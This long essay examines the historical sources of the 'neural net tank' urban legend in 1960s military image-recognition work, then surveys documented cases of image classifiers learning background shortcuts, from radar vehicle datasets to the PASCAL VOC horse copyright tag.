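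Cain's staff attended two briefings that March, one on the Perceptron and one on a rival machine called CONFLEX, and summarised them in the CIA's *Report on Perceptron and Conflex Concerning Automated Image Recognition* (1963). They found the Perceptron work thorough but slow, and noted that the Navy would stop paying for it in June. Attached to their memo is a design for a photo-interpretation machine that would have handled real photographs. Its designers planned to find objects first and only then pass them to a recognition device. One of their methods compares the intensity *A* of each point with the points in a square frame around it, and marks the point as part of an object if

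|*A* − *m*| ≥ max(1, *K*σ)

where *m* is the average intensity in the frame, σ is the standard deviation, and *K* was 2 in the trials. If the whole picture becomes brighter by the same amount, *A* and *m* rise together and σ stays the same, so the method marks the same points. Here too, engineers had discarded overall brightness before the machine learned anything. They did so because they wanted to find small objects on varied ground, and there is no sign that they had heard of a failed tank detector.

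Groups other than Philco were doing similar work. A 1966 contract document that O'Connor quotes lists four promising systems, including a Tactical Target Recognizer for the Army and the Minos II, which Stanford researchers built for the Army's Fort Monmouth. The Stanford Research Institute, now SRI, also studied ways to simplify aerial photographs for a small recognition machine. A report it has put online (SRI 2021) covers removing the grey scale and producing solid outlines. An audience in Los Angeles could therefore have heard about any of several machines.

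### A tank test from 1966

*Analysis of Prenormalization Techniques for Imagery Screening* describes in detail one project that tested a learning machine on photographs of tanks. It is a contractor's final report, dated 29 April 1966 and released in 2005 with the contractor's name blacked out. The engineers had planned to use the CONFLEX machine, but its disc memory broke down, so they simulated the machine on general-purpose computers.

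The designers wanted a machine that would recognise an object wherever it lay in the picture and whichever way it pointed. A narrow slit moved across the photograph at one angle after another while a sensor measured the light that came through. Moving an object changed only when its trace appeared in the signal, and turning it changed only the order of the traces. Ten filters compared the signal with ten reference curves, and a counter for each filter recorded how often the match was close enough. The learning program received only these ten counts, not the picture.

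The program spread each count over 100 cells. A count at half the maximum, for example, set 50 cells to +1 and 50 to −1. This gave 1,000 cell values *d*<sub>*i*</sub>, which the program multiplied by weights *w*<sub>*i*</sub> that all started at zero. The sign of the sum

*S* = Σ *w*<sub>*i*</sub> *d*<sub>*i*</sub>

was its answer. If the answer was wrong, or the sum too small to count as certain, the program replaced each weight with *w*<sub>*i*</sub> + *y* *d*<sub>*i*</sub>, where *y* is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. It went through the training examples again and again until it made no mistakes.

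The engineers then tested it on new pictures. It correctly identified 88.9% of the tanks and 61.4% of the backgrounds, which included both natural terrain and other man-made objects. They gave the overall score as 84.3%. These three figures reveal the share *t* of test samples that showed tanks:

0.889*t* + 0.614(1 − *t*) = 0.843, so *t* ≈ 0.83

About five sixths of the samples were tanks, so a machine that labeled every sample "tank" would have scored about 83%, only one percentage point less than this one.

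The machine had some skill, although its overall score doesn't show it. It labeled 88.9% of the tanks and 38.6% of the backgrounds as tanks, so on an evenly divided set it would have scored about 75%. That may not have been enough to help photo-interpreters. Suppose that 100 photographs in a batch of 10,000 show tanks. At the same rates, the machine would flag about 3,910 photographs, of which 89 would show tanks. The interpreters could skip about three fifths of the batch, but they would miss 11 photographs that show tanks.

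It isn't clear that the skill had anything to do with tanks. The pictures came from both the Army and the Air Force, and the engineers thought that measuring picture quality was far beyond the scope of the project. If most of the tank pictures came from one source, some peculiarity of its film might have been enough to separate the classes.

The test that mattered most to the engineers couldn't have exposed such a shortcut. They tested the trained machine on tanks in four orientations, and it got 45 of 50, 45 of 52, 45 of 52 and 43 of 52 right. They concluded, reasonably, that accuracy didn't depend on rotation. But rotating a photograph doesn't change its brightness, its grain or the season when it was taken, so a machine that had learned any of these would have passed at least as easily as one that had learned to recognize tanks.

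Plain brightness is nevertheless unlikely to have been the cause. The engineers describe the filters' comparison as a tailored form of the standard correlation measure from statistics. The standard version subtracts the signal's average and divides by its spread, so the sequences (2, 4, 6), (3, 5, 7) and (4, 8, 12) all have the same correlation with any reference curve. If the tailored form kept both steps, a roll of film that was darker throughout, as in Minsky's version of the legend, would have made little difference, though sharp shadows could still have changed the shape of the signal.

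The engineers controlled for light in another experiment, on a second machine. This machine analysed the frequencies in the scanner's signal and passed 400 values to the learning program instead of ten counts. They tested it on pairs of geometric shapes, such as a circle and an octagon, all with the same transparent area on an opaque background. Because every shape let through the same amount of light, the machine had to tell them apart some other way. It got every circle and octagon right after three examples of each, but only 54.2% of the squares when it had to tell them from rectangles. The engineers describe no comparable precaution for the tank photographs.

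They also warned that "over-training" might have caused some of the errors. Because training continued until there were no mistakes, both machines had adapted to very poor examples as well as good ones. This is close to what people now call overfitting, which is not part of the usual legend.

They complained that each company seemed to pick test photographs that suited its own device, "since good results promote any program". They wanted a shared library of film of varying quality, showing many kinds of target in different surroundings and seasons. A detector that had learned to recognise the weather instead of tanks would have had trouble with such a library.

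| Machine | What it received | Could it have learned overall brightness? | Military tanks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark I Perceptron, 1961 | Silhouettes traced by hand | No, the tracing removed it | No |
| Philco network, 1962–64 | Filtered aerial photographs in black and white | Probably not | Yes |
| Slit-scanning machine, 1966 | Ten counts per photograph | Probably not | Yes |

None of these machines closely matches the one in the legend. This doesn't refute Fredkin, who may have heard a talk about an earlier or cruder version, or about a machine whose papers nobody has found.

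### From a question to a legend

Branwen has proposed how Fredkin's question became the printed story. In his account, Kanal and Randall, or a colleague, present their network at a meeting some time between 1960 and 1963. Fredkin asks whether it has learned to detect brightness, and nobody can answer on the spot. Someone in the audience likes the question and repeats it, and after a few retellings people describe the possible flaw as something that happened. The Army then classifies the results, so the researchers can't publish the evidence that would correct the rumour. To give the story an ending, tellers invent ways the error was discovered, and one version eventually reaches Dreyfus, who prints it.

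This account explains why a seemingly definite failure has left no report, and why versions differ so much on how the error was discovered, since there was no discovery to remember. It also fits the sunshine in the early printed versions. Branwen mentions another possible trace, Tom White's 2017 recollection that Minsky had told a version in classes at MIT about twenty years earlier, apparently with the detail that the results were "classified". Kanal's results really were classified, but anyone might add secrecy to a story about the military.

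The connection with Philco is the weakest part. Fredkin names no speaker, company or year, and his account differs from Philco's work. He remembered a random net that someone had trained, whereas Kanal stressed that his team designed theirs using statistics. He also remembered two pictures of one field, whereas the Philco team used a collection of aerial photographs. But he may have used "random net" loosely, and a speaker with a hundred photographs might have shown only two. Branwen points out that Fredkin's company was based in Los Angeles and did imaging work for military customers, so it is natural that he attended such a talk, but this doesn't help identify the speaker.

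Fredkin also gave his account late, in 2013, when the story had been in print for more than twenty years, and he was writing to a man who had helped make it famous. In the 1960s he could have asked a question about brightness, then later added the sunshine, or even the tanks, from a version he had read. Dreyfus's version also has the tanks in sunshine, so the two accounts may agree about the weather only because Fredkin knew Dreyfus's.

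The Philco team was not as silent as Branwen says. The contents list of Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977) includes a paper on automatic imagery screening that Harley, Kanal and Randall first published in 1968. Kanal recalled that the paper defended their approach against optical and trainable systems. The team therefore had at least one chance to answer a rumour about their network, though they may never have heard it.

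Branwen argues against the idea that some other Army project was the source. He says such projects would have produced more papers and declassified reports, and that tanks don't seem to have been a major concern of early neural-network research. The 1966 study is such a declassified report, and tanks were among its targets. It is too late to be the work that Fredkin heard about around 1963, but it shows that people may have found no other candidates because of where they looked.

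In a more cautious version of the theory, Fredkin asked his question about somebody's machine, not necessarily Philco's, and the question grew into the story. That is plausible, and it is the only explanation from someone who claimed to have been there. But the question was an obvious one. Minsky asked his Italian friend a similar question about the Bach scores, and other people may have asked about other pictures of tanks without writing it down.

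Two kinds of record could still settle much of this. A programme from the Los Angeles meeting might name the speaker. Philco's final reports, which neither Kanal nor Branwen quotes, would show whether anyone tested the network on new photographs and what happened. Such papers may still be found. O'Connor says he was the first to publish any record of the American intelligence agencies' evaluation of the Mark I Perceptron, almost sixty years after Lundahl asked Cain about it.

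## When does a network learn the background instead of the object?

Fredkin suspected that the network he heard about in Los Angeles could only tell a bright picture from a dim one. A single threshold unit is enough for that. Give it the *n* pixels of a photograph, each with a value from 0 for black to 255 for white, and set every weight to 1. Its sum is then the total light in the picture:

*S* = *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> + … + *x*<sub>*n*</sub> = *n* × average brightness

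Suppose each photograph has 400 pixels, with an average brightness of 150 in every sunny photograph and 90 in every cloudy one. The pixel values add up to 60,000 for a sunny photograph and 36,000 for a cloudy one, so a unit that outputs yes when the sum is above 48,000 correctly separates all the sunny photographs from the cloudy ones.

Adding up pixels can also turn a faint cue into a strong one. Suppose sunshine raises each pixel's brightness by 10, while the same pixel varies from picture to picture with a standard deviation of 50. One pixel is almost useless on its own. But the sum over 400 pixels rises by 4,000, and if the pixels vary independently, its standard deviation is 50 × √400 = 1,000. A threshold halfway between the two averages would get about 98% of the pictures right. Neighbouring pixels in real photographs vary together, so the gain is smaller, but sunshine still brightens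 nearly all of them. A tank covers a few pixels, which differ from photograph to photograph, so no fixed set of weights detects it well. A single threshold unit working on raw pixels is therefore much better at measuring the light than at finding tanks.

### What an edge filter removes

Some engineers of the 1960s, including the Philco team, filtered their photographs before feeding them to the network. A simple Laplacian filter replaces each pixel with four times its value minus the values of its four neighbours. In a patch where every pixel is 100, the result is 4 × 100 − 4 × 100 = 0. Brightening the whole patch by 50 gives 4 × 150 − 4 × 150, which is also 0.

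The result is different at the edge of a shadow. If a sunlit pixel and three of its neighbours each have a value of 100, and the fourth neighbour is in shadow at 40, the filter gives 400 − 340 = 60. It still gives 60 if every value rises by 50. Under cloud, however, light reaches the ground from all over the sky and brightens the shadows. If that raises the shadowed pixel to 70 while the others stay at 100, the result falls to 30.

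| What the filter receives | Pixel | Neighbours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | 100 | 100, 100, 100, 100 | 0 |
| Flat ground, 50 added | 150 | 150, 150, 150, 150 | 0 |
| Shadow edge in sunshine | 100 | 100, 100, 100, 40 | 60 |
| Shadow edge in sunshine, 50 added | 150 | 150, 150, 150, 90 | 60 |
| Shadow edge in flat light | 100 | 100, 100, 100, 70 | 30 |
| Shadow edge in sunshine, all values doubled | 200 | 200, 200, 200, 80 | 120 |

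The filter therefore resolves Fredkin's objection if the sunny picture is lighter by the same amount everywhere. It doesn't resolve the Dreyfus brothers' version or Whitby's, which depend on shadows. The last row matters for Minsky's version because developing a film differently may stretch the whole brightness scale instead of shifting it, which would change every edge in the picture.

Converting the result to pure black and white, as the Philco team did with its pictures, could even make shadows a clearer cue. If the conversion keeps only edges above 45, the shadow's edge remains only in the sunny picture.

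### Twenty photographs and an early layer

Ribeiro and colleagues made a shortcut almost inevitable by using 20 pictures, a cue that perfectly separated the two classes, and early-layer features that carry little information about shape. These conditions alone don't explain why a logistic regression, given thousands of features that might fit 20 pictures, would rely on those that respond to snow.

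In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) analyse this kind of design, where a simple classifier uses features from an already trained network. When some weighting of the features separates the training classes perfectly, ordinary training moves the regression towards the "max-margin" solution. This is the set of weights with the smallest sum of squares that still puts every training picture's score on the correct side of zero by at least 1. A feature with large values needs only a small weight to produce such a score, so the solution favours features that vary a lot.

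For example, suppose a snow feature is +5 with snow and −5 without, and a muzzle feature is +1 for wolves and −1 for huskies. If all the wolves in the training pictures stand in snow and none of the huskies do, both features fit those pictures equally well. The weights must satisfy 5*w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> ≥ 1, and the smallest that do are 5/26 for snow and 1/26 for the muzzle. Snow therefore supplies 25/26 of the score and the muzzle 1/26. A husky in snow scores 25/26 − 1/26, which is well above zero, so the classifier outputs "wolf". In the real experiment, snow filled much of each wolf picture and probably changed many early features together, as sunshine changes many pixels together.

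Holstege and colleagues propose whitening the features: centring them, removing the correlations between them and giving every direction the same variance. They tested this on 1,000 artificial examples in which a misleading cue agreed with the label 90% of the time and had values five times as large as the real feature's. An ordinary regression relied on the cue and used irrelevant noise to fit the exceptions. Whitening greatly improved accuracy on new data in which the cue was useless.

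It would not have rescued the husky classifier, though. For large samples with more features than examples, their formulas give the ratio of the real feature's weight to the cue's, after allowing for the difference in scale:

ratio = (1 + σ² − ρ²) / (ρσ²)

Here σ² is the noise in each of the two features, and ρ is 2*κ* − 1, where *κ* is the share of examples in which cue and label agree. With the noise from their test (σ² = 0.01), the ratio is about 46 when the cue agrees 90% of the time and 5 when it agrees 99% of the time. As agreement approaches 100%, the ratio falls to 1. Whitening removes the cue's advantage in size, but if snow and wolves always appear together, nothing in the data favors the animal over the snow, and a husky in snow is as likely to be labeled a wolf as a husky.

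A late layer would have given the regression more useful features. Google trained Inception on ImageNet, whose classes include both huskies and timber wolves, so the last layers must hold information that separates the two. They also hold information about backgrounds, and the balance differs between networks. *Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Vision Models* (2025) includes a test on Spawrious, a set of dog pictures in which each of four breeds appears against different backgrounds in training and testing. With one random training picture per breed, a classifier using features from the network DINO-v2 got 68.1% right. With features from MoCo-v3 it got 31.8%, not much better than guessing. One picture per breed is very little to learn from even without misleading backgrounds, so the low score isn't due only to the shortcut.

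Late layers are also less dependable if they have learned from the biased pictures. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, trained some blocks of a network on biased data and others on clean data, and measured how much each block added to the errors. No single block was responsible. The early layers mostly added errors by encoding the misleading cue, and the late ones mostly by losing features that would have identified the object. That can't have happened to Inception in the husky experiment, because nobody retrained it for that experiment.

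### Why training settles on simple cues

Networks that learn all their own features also tend to rely on the easy cue, which researchers call simplicity bias. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) recounts a 2020 experiment by Shah and colleagues. Each picture joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, with a 0 beside a car in one class and a 1 beside a truck in the other. Either half was enough to determine the class. The trained networks used only the digit, and swapping the photograph didn't change their output. Larger networks and several standard remedies didn't help. But the 2026 paper reports that networks do use the photographs under its own method, which treats the strongest components of the training dynamics as the features. The bias therefore comes from the usual ways of training, not from a limit on what networks can learn.

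Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a theory of when a network will give up a simple cue. They treat learning as finding the shortest description of the training labels. A rule *p* costs *L*(*p*) bits to describe, and then *D*(*p*) extra bits for each of the *N* pictures, because its predictions are imperfect:

cost = *L*(*p*) + *N* × *D*(*p*)

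A simple cue has a low *L* and a high *D*, so it wins when there are few pictures. The network should switch to the object's shape once

*N* > (*L*<sub>shape</sub> − *L*<sub>cue</sub>) / (*D*<sub>cue</sub> − *D*<sub>shape</sub>)

Suppose that shape determines the label perfectly but takes 1,000 bits more to describe than brightness (an invented figure). The switch then depends on how often brightness agrees with the label:

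| Brightness agrees with the label | Extra bits per picture | Pictures needed before shape wins |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.469 | about 2,100 |
| 99% | 0.081 | about 12,400 |
| 99.9% | 0.011 | about 87,700 |
| 100% | 0 | no number is enough |

Even if a few wolves had stood on grass, 20 pictures would have been far too few for the husky classifier to switch from using the background to using the animal. In the tank story, the background matches the label in every picture, so nothing in the theory would make a network change its rule.

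Marty and colleagues tested the theory on coloured digits. The networks had to decide whether a digit was less or greater than 5, and colour was a simpler but less reliable cue than shape. The networks moved from colour to shape as the training set grew, though more gradually than the theory predicts. Across all the experiments, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

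Some of these experiments also showed that more data can do harm. The researchers added small watermarks that revealed which sub-collection a picture came from, and so how colour and label were related in that sub-collection. Learning all the watermarks was hard, so networks relied on the digit when trained on a moderate amount of data, but used the watermarks instead when trained on more. A large collection of tank photographs might similarly allow a network to recognise each photographer's film.

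Simplicity only partly explains why networks learn shortcuts. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, models can learn a shortcut that is no easier than the intended rule, and tend to do so when the relevant features are noisier than the shortcut cue. Camouflage creates this situation because it obscures the tank but not the weather. A preference for simple functions isn't always harmful. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) describes it as present even before training, and cites work in which a stronger preference improved performance on image tasks.

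### Would a modern network make the same mistake?

Branwen argues in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* that a modern network would be much less likely to learn plain brightness. He had in mind the convolutional networks of 2017, which slide small filters across a picture. His reasons are good for brightness, but most have little to do with whether a network learns backgrounds such as snow or sky.

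| Practice | Effect on overall brightness | Effect on snow or sky |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising pixel values | Removes it, if done for each picture separately | Almost none |
| Random cropping, flipping and recolouring | Weakens it, if the brightness changes are large | Little |
| Pretraining | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Varied data with many classes | Makes it a poor cue | Weakens accidental links but keeps real ones |

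Normalising shifts and rescales pixel values to a standard range, which leaves the snow in a picture lighter than the dog. It can remove differences in overall brightness between pictures, depending on the method. If a program subtracts each picture's own average, a sunny picture averaging 150 and a cloudy one averaging 90 both end up averaging 0. Many programs instead subtract the same number from every picture, such as the average of the whole collection. If that number is 120, the two pictures end up averaging +30 and −30, and a threshold unit can separate them as easily as before.

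Randomly brightening and darkening the pictures helps only if the changes are large enough to make the sunny and cloudy ones overlap in brightness. Changes of up to 20 in either direction leave the sunny pictures between 130 and 170 and the cloudy ones between 70 and 110, so brightness still separates them perfectly. With changes of up to 60, all equally likely, the best brightness rule gets 75% right. Cropping and flipping leave most of the snow in place. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) uses an image generator to make four versions of each training picture with different backgrounds. That would break the link between wolves and snow, but someone must first decide that the background is irrelevant.

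Branwen adds that convolutional networks are built to find edges. They can still measure light, because averaging the output of a filter with equal weights over the whole picture gives the average brightness. The networks that Clark and colleagues trained on darkened animals and brightened vehicles came to depend on lightness. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) supports Branwen's point for ordinary photographs. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues removed shape, texture or colour from pictures and found that convolutional networks relied mainly on local shape. But a network that relies on local shape could still learn the background, since fir trees behind a wolf have local shapes too. The same study found that models for remote sensing, the field closest to the old aerial photographs, depended more on texture.

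Researchers have tested the pretraining argument more directly than the others. Branwen expects a network that has already learned about edges from ImageNet to have trouble discarding them in favour of brightness. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, tinted ImageNet photographs. In one experiment, half the training pictures had a colour specific to their class and the rest had a random one, while every test picture had a random colour. Pretrained networks were hardly more robust than networks trained from scratch with the same accuracy on pictures like those in training. When only the test pictures were tinted, the pretrained networks were much more robust, so pretraining helped with unfamiliar conditions but hardly at all with a bias in the training data.

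A tank in sunshine combines the two cases, because the training set is biased and contains no such picture. Cohen-Wang and colleagues show that in logistic regression, training fixes the weights only in directions in which the data vary, and leaves the starting weights unchanged in all others. If tanks and cloud always appear together, the data can't show which of them should count, and the result may depend on the starting weights. Pretraining sets those weights, so it might help more against a perfect cue than against an imperfect one. This is a conjecture, because the theorem excludes perfectly separable data, but it is the best case for Branwen's argument. Marty and colleagues also expect pretraining to help with small datasets, since it makes complex features easier to learn.

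Changing the training data worked better. Cohen-Wang and colleagues adapted a pretrained network to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond. They trained it on 64 pictures, pairing each real portrait with a copy edited to have the other hair colour, and got a more robust classifier than by training on all of CelebA. The equivalent for the husky-or-wolf classifier would be a few photographs of each animal, with and without snow.

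A network can learn backgrounds even from varied data, because many links between backgrounds and objects are real. Branwen says that varied data should make it hard for one trick to work across many classes, which is convincing for brightness, since a thousand classes can't each have their own level of light. But CLIP, a network trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, recognised 88.3% of waterbirds against water and only 70.1% against land, according to *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022). *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) found that railway tracks led CLIP to predict a locomotive or bullet train even when the object was something else. Scale helps somewhat. In *From What to How* (2025), misleading cues affected CLIP less than they affected linear classifiers, and larger versions of CLIP did better than smaller ones.

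Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, measured the effect of backgrounds on 35 networks, including CLIP. They cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasted them into scenes that originally showed something else, from closely related classes to very different ones. Every network became less accurate as the mismatch grew, by about 9 to 19 percentage points. Natural scenes accounted for most of the drop, while settings such as rooms sometimes had the opposite effect. Six representative networks also identified 13.3% of objects from the background alone, choosing among a thousand classes. But the networks were only about 12 to 16 points less accurate with objects on plain backgrounds than with the original photographs, so they had mostly learned the object and used the background as well.

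A wrong output doesn't prove that a network has missed the object. In one vision transformer, Bersch and colleagues found errors in which many image patches pointed to the correct object but the final output did not. Giving the patches more weight raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points. Vision-language models differ in how they use the background. In *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026), removing it raised LLaVA's accuracy at naming objects from 62% to 71% and lowered InternVL's from 91% to 76%.

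A model that does worse on animals photographed against unusual backgrounds may not be making the husky classifier's mistake. *SwordBench* (2026) describes CounterAnimal, a collection of photographs that shows Arctic foxes, polar bears and ptarmigans against both snow and greenery. CLIP models do worse on the unusual backgrounds, but *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) found that removing the backgrounds hardly changed the gap for two of these models, which was about 10 points for one and 6 for the other. One likely reason is that Arctic foxes and ptarmigans are white in winter and mostly brown in summer, so the animal changes along with the background.

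## Which real systems have made this mistake by accident?

A classifier of radar pictures can learn the ground around a vehicle, though not the weather, because radar works through cloud and in the dark. Since the late 1990s, researchers have used MSTAR, a collection of radar pictures from the US Air Force Research Laboratory and the defence research agency DARPA, to test programs that recognise military vehicles. It covers ten kinds of vehicle, two of them tanks, and each picture shows one vehicle in the middle of a patch of ground. Good networks now identify about 99% of the test pictures correctly, and they could get about three quarters of them right with the vehicle removed.

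### Military vehicles on radar

In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) blacked out the central 96 × 96 pixels of every MSTAR picture, leaving a frame of ground 16 pixels wide, and trained a modern network on what remained. The network named the right vehicle in 73.3% of the test pictures from the ground alone, compared with 10% for guessing. Another network, given only a 64 × 64 square around the vehicle, got 98.5%.

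Shaya reports that Schumacher and colleagues showed in 2004 and 2005 that several methods for recognizing vehicles in the MSTAR radar pictures owed their high scores to ground that was identical in the training and test pictures. The radar looked down at 17 degrees for the training pictures and 15 degrees for the test pictures, which changed the view of each vehicle slightly, but the vehicle apparently stayed in the same spot. Nobody seems to have planned this, and the details of the collection that might explain it aren't public. It is the closest documented case to the tank story, though MSTAR is a research benchmark rather than a detector built for the army.

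Belloni, Balleri and colleagues (2017) mention in *SAR image dataset of military ground targets with multiple poses for ATR* that some methods did well on MSTAR even with the vehicles hidden. They offer their own dataset, which they made by scanning model vehicles about a metre and a half long in a laboratory.

Shaya's 73.3% measures how much the ground reveals, not how much an ordinary network trained on whole pictures relies on it. *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis* (Belloni, Aouf and colleagues, 2021) tried to measure that reliance by training a network on whole pictures and blacking out parts of them only in the test.

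| Visible in the test pictures | Correct |
|---|---|
| Everything | 98% |
| Everything except the vehicle's radar shadow | 65% |
| Everything except the ground | 33% |
| Everything except the vehicle | 27% |
| Only the ground | 23% |

Hiding the ground reduced accuracy almost as much as hiding the vehicle. But the network had not been trained on pictures with blacked-out areas, so these scores reflect both the missing information and the unfamiliar input. The results for individual vehicles are more informative. The network recognised 70% of the pictures of one armoured personnel carrier, the BTR-70, when only the ground was visible, but 5% when the ground was hidden. It also recognised 97% of the ZIL trucks from the ground alone, though Belloni and colleagues suspect that it may have defaulted to "ZIL" when the evidence was poor.

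*Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) measures each image region's contribution with Shapley values, which average what a region adds to the result over all combinations of the other regions. Here too, the vehicle and the ground contribute most and the shadow least. The ground's share rises early in training, as one would expect of a cue that is easy to learn.

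Shaya cites a fairer test, in which Geng and colleagues put the vehicles in the test pictures on different ground. Accuracy on MSTAR fell to between 50% and 60%. That is a large drop, but the accuracy is still five or six times what guessing would achieve.

A newer collection, ATRNet-STAR, was supposed to be harder. It has 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene, and its makers criticised MSTAR for having only one grass field. But its ordinary test divides the pictures at random, which can't expose a shortcut that works throughout the collection. On that test, Shaya's network got 90.8% right with whole pictures and 63.3% with the vehicle covered by a black square, where guessing would get 2.5%. The square's position could have helped the network identify the vehicle, so Shaya also trained a network on the position alone, which got 5.2% right.

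The collection also has a test in which networks train on vehicles on sandstone and bare soil, then have to recognise vehicles in a factory, a city and a wood.

| Visible to the network | New pictures, training scenes | New scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Surroundings only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Square around the vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |

The background shortcut explains only part of the fall from 96.8% to 22.8%, though the fall resembles the Pentagon's trial in the legend. The last row shows that removing the surroundings in both training and testing raises the score in new scenes by 8 points, so the surroundings were reducing accuracy, but the score still drops by 64 points. The surroundings probably account for more than 8 points, because the square kept around each vehicle measures 80 × 80 pixels, while the median box around a vehicle measures 45 × 45. About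 two thirds of what Shaya calls "target only" is therefore ground. Even so, most of the fall may have other causes, such as changes in how the vehicle itself appears to the radar in cluttered places.

Shaya repeated the tests with SARATR-X, a network first trained on about 180,000 unlabeled radar pictures. It did as well as the first network on both ordinary tests with whole pictures, but 4 to 6 points better when the vehicle was removed, so it was using more information from the ground. Shaya suggests that learning to fill in missing parts of radar pictures teaches a network a great deal about terrain, but hasn't tested this.

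Kauffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Reveals Clever Hans Effects in Unsupervised Learning Models*, found shortcuts outside radar too, in several popular image models trained without labels. Using medical and industrial pictures, they showed that classifiers built on such models lost accuracy when the mix of data changed. Such a shortcut is a problem because everyone who builds on the model inherits it.

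### Bubbles, fingers and fishing boats

*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University, describing an accident of his own that closely resembles the tank story. His project was to recognise 54 classes of insects. The specimens were kept in vials, in boxes sorted by class. Student workers photographed them in alcohol one box at a time, so different classes were photographed on different days. Bubbles formed in the alcohol and differed from day to day. The classifier did surprisingly well, but an explanation map showed that it was identifying classes by the bubbles instead of the insects. Dietterich was embarrassed to have made "the oldest mistake in the book (even if it was apocryphal)".

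Dietterich's account is first-hand testimony about his own failure, and nobody has found as much for the tank story. But it is short and gives no accuracy figures, before or after. The evidence for the bubbles is a map, and such maps can mislead. The project's web page, Oregon State University's *Insect Identification for Environmental Monitoring and Ecological Science*, confirms that the group photographed insects in alcohol but doesn't mention bubbles. It describes a program that automatically cuts the insects out of their background, which would have removed most of the bubbles, so the accident probably concerned other pictures or a later stage of the work.

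His remedy is to randomise the order of the photographs, even if one has no idea what might go wrong. Unlike every other precaution, this doesn't require anyone to foresee the problem. If the students had drawn vials at random from all the boxes, each day's bubbles would have appeared with every class, and the day would have predicted the class about as well as a random guess among 54.

Branwen's essay describes a similar case from a public competition on the website Kaggle, where entrants had to identify fish in photographs from fishing boats. Gidi Shperber adapted a pretrained network, which seemed to solve the problem almost immediately but then did badly on the competition's own validation pictures. The kind of fish was correlated with the boat, so the network could guess the fish by recognising the boat. The validation test exposed this mistake before anyone relied on the result.

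Sometimes a network relies on a plainly irrelevant cue, but nobody has shown that this does any harm. AI Weirdness' *When data is messy* (2020) describes how researchers in Tübingen examined which parts of a picture mattered most when a network identified a tench, a freshwater fish. They found that it relied on human fingers against a green background, because most of the tench pictures showed anglers holding up their catch. Fingers are a good cue for sorting more photographs of this kind. The network might fail on a picture of a tench in a pond, but the article doesn't report such a test.

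### Horses with a copyright mark

The best-known accidental shortcut comes from PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 pictures with 20 classes of object that was for years a standard test in computer vision. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined a classifier based on Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the edge patterns in each part of a picture. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a classifier's output back to the pixels. For some horse pictures, it traced the output to the lower left corner, where a small tag gave the source of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag.

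The researchers then edited individual pictures, which gave much better evidence than the map. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the classifier detected a horse.

*Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explains that a program had collected the pictures from the photo site Flickr, and that the horse pictures in particular often carried a copyright mark. Neither the organisers nor the competitors noticed these tags for many years, though the results contained a hint. Average precision is a score out of 100 for how well a classifier ranks pictures of a class above all others. The Fisher vector classifier got 80 for horses but only 48 for cows, 50 for sheep and 42 for dogs. A neural network got 82 for horses and was far ahead on the other three. The older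 method's unusually high score for horses was a reason to check how it recognised them.

Lapuschkin and colleagues don't report how far the overall score for horses falls without the tags. Only about a fifth of the horse pictures have tags, so removing the tags could make the classifier miss at most about a fifth of its horses. Many of the other horse pictures came from show-jumping, and a method that automatically groups similar maps showed that the classifier also used hurdles and other riding equipment. It recognised boats mainly by the water at the bottom of the picture, and it labelled a shipwreck on dry land an aeroplane.

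The tag also misled a quite different program, an anomaly detector described in *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020). The researchers treated horses as the anomaly and ordinary ImageNet pictures as the norm. The detector's maps highlighted the tags, as well as bars, grids and fences.

The neural network that Lapuschkin and colleagues compared with the Fisher vector classifier did not use the tag. The researchers attributed this partly to its pretraining on ImageNet, which has separate classes for zebras and a type of horse. But the network had another shortcut, which its makers had created unknowingly. It accepted only square pictures, so a program padded the others by repeating their border pixels. In aeroplane pictures this usually produced smooth bands of blue, which the network used to recognise aeroplanes. Changing the padding method strongly affected its output. The researchers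 missed this shortcut when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by eye, and found it only through automatic grouping.

### Hospitals, knees and beer

In medical imaging, a classifier's shortcut can be the hospital an image came from. Zech and colleagues (2018), in *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs*, trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH X-rays. A network could tell the two sources apart almost without error, so it could do well at detecting pneumonia by recognizing which X-rays came from Mount Sinai.

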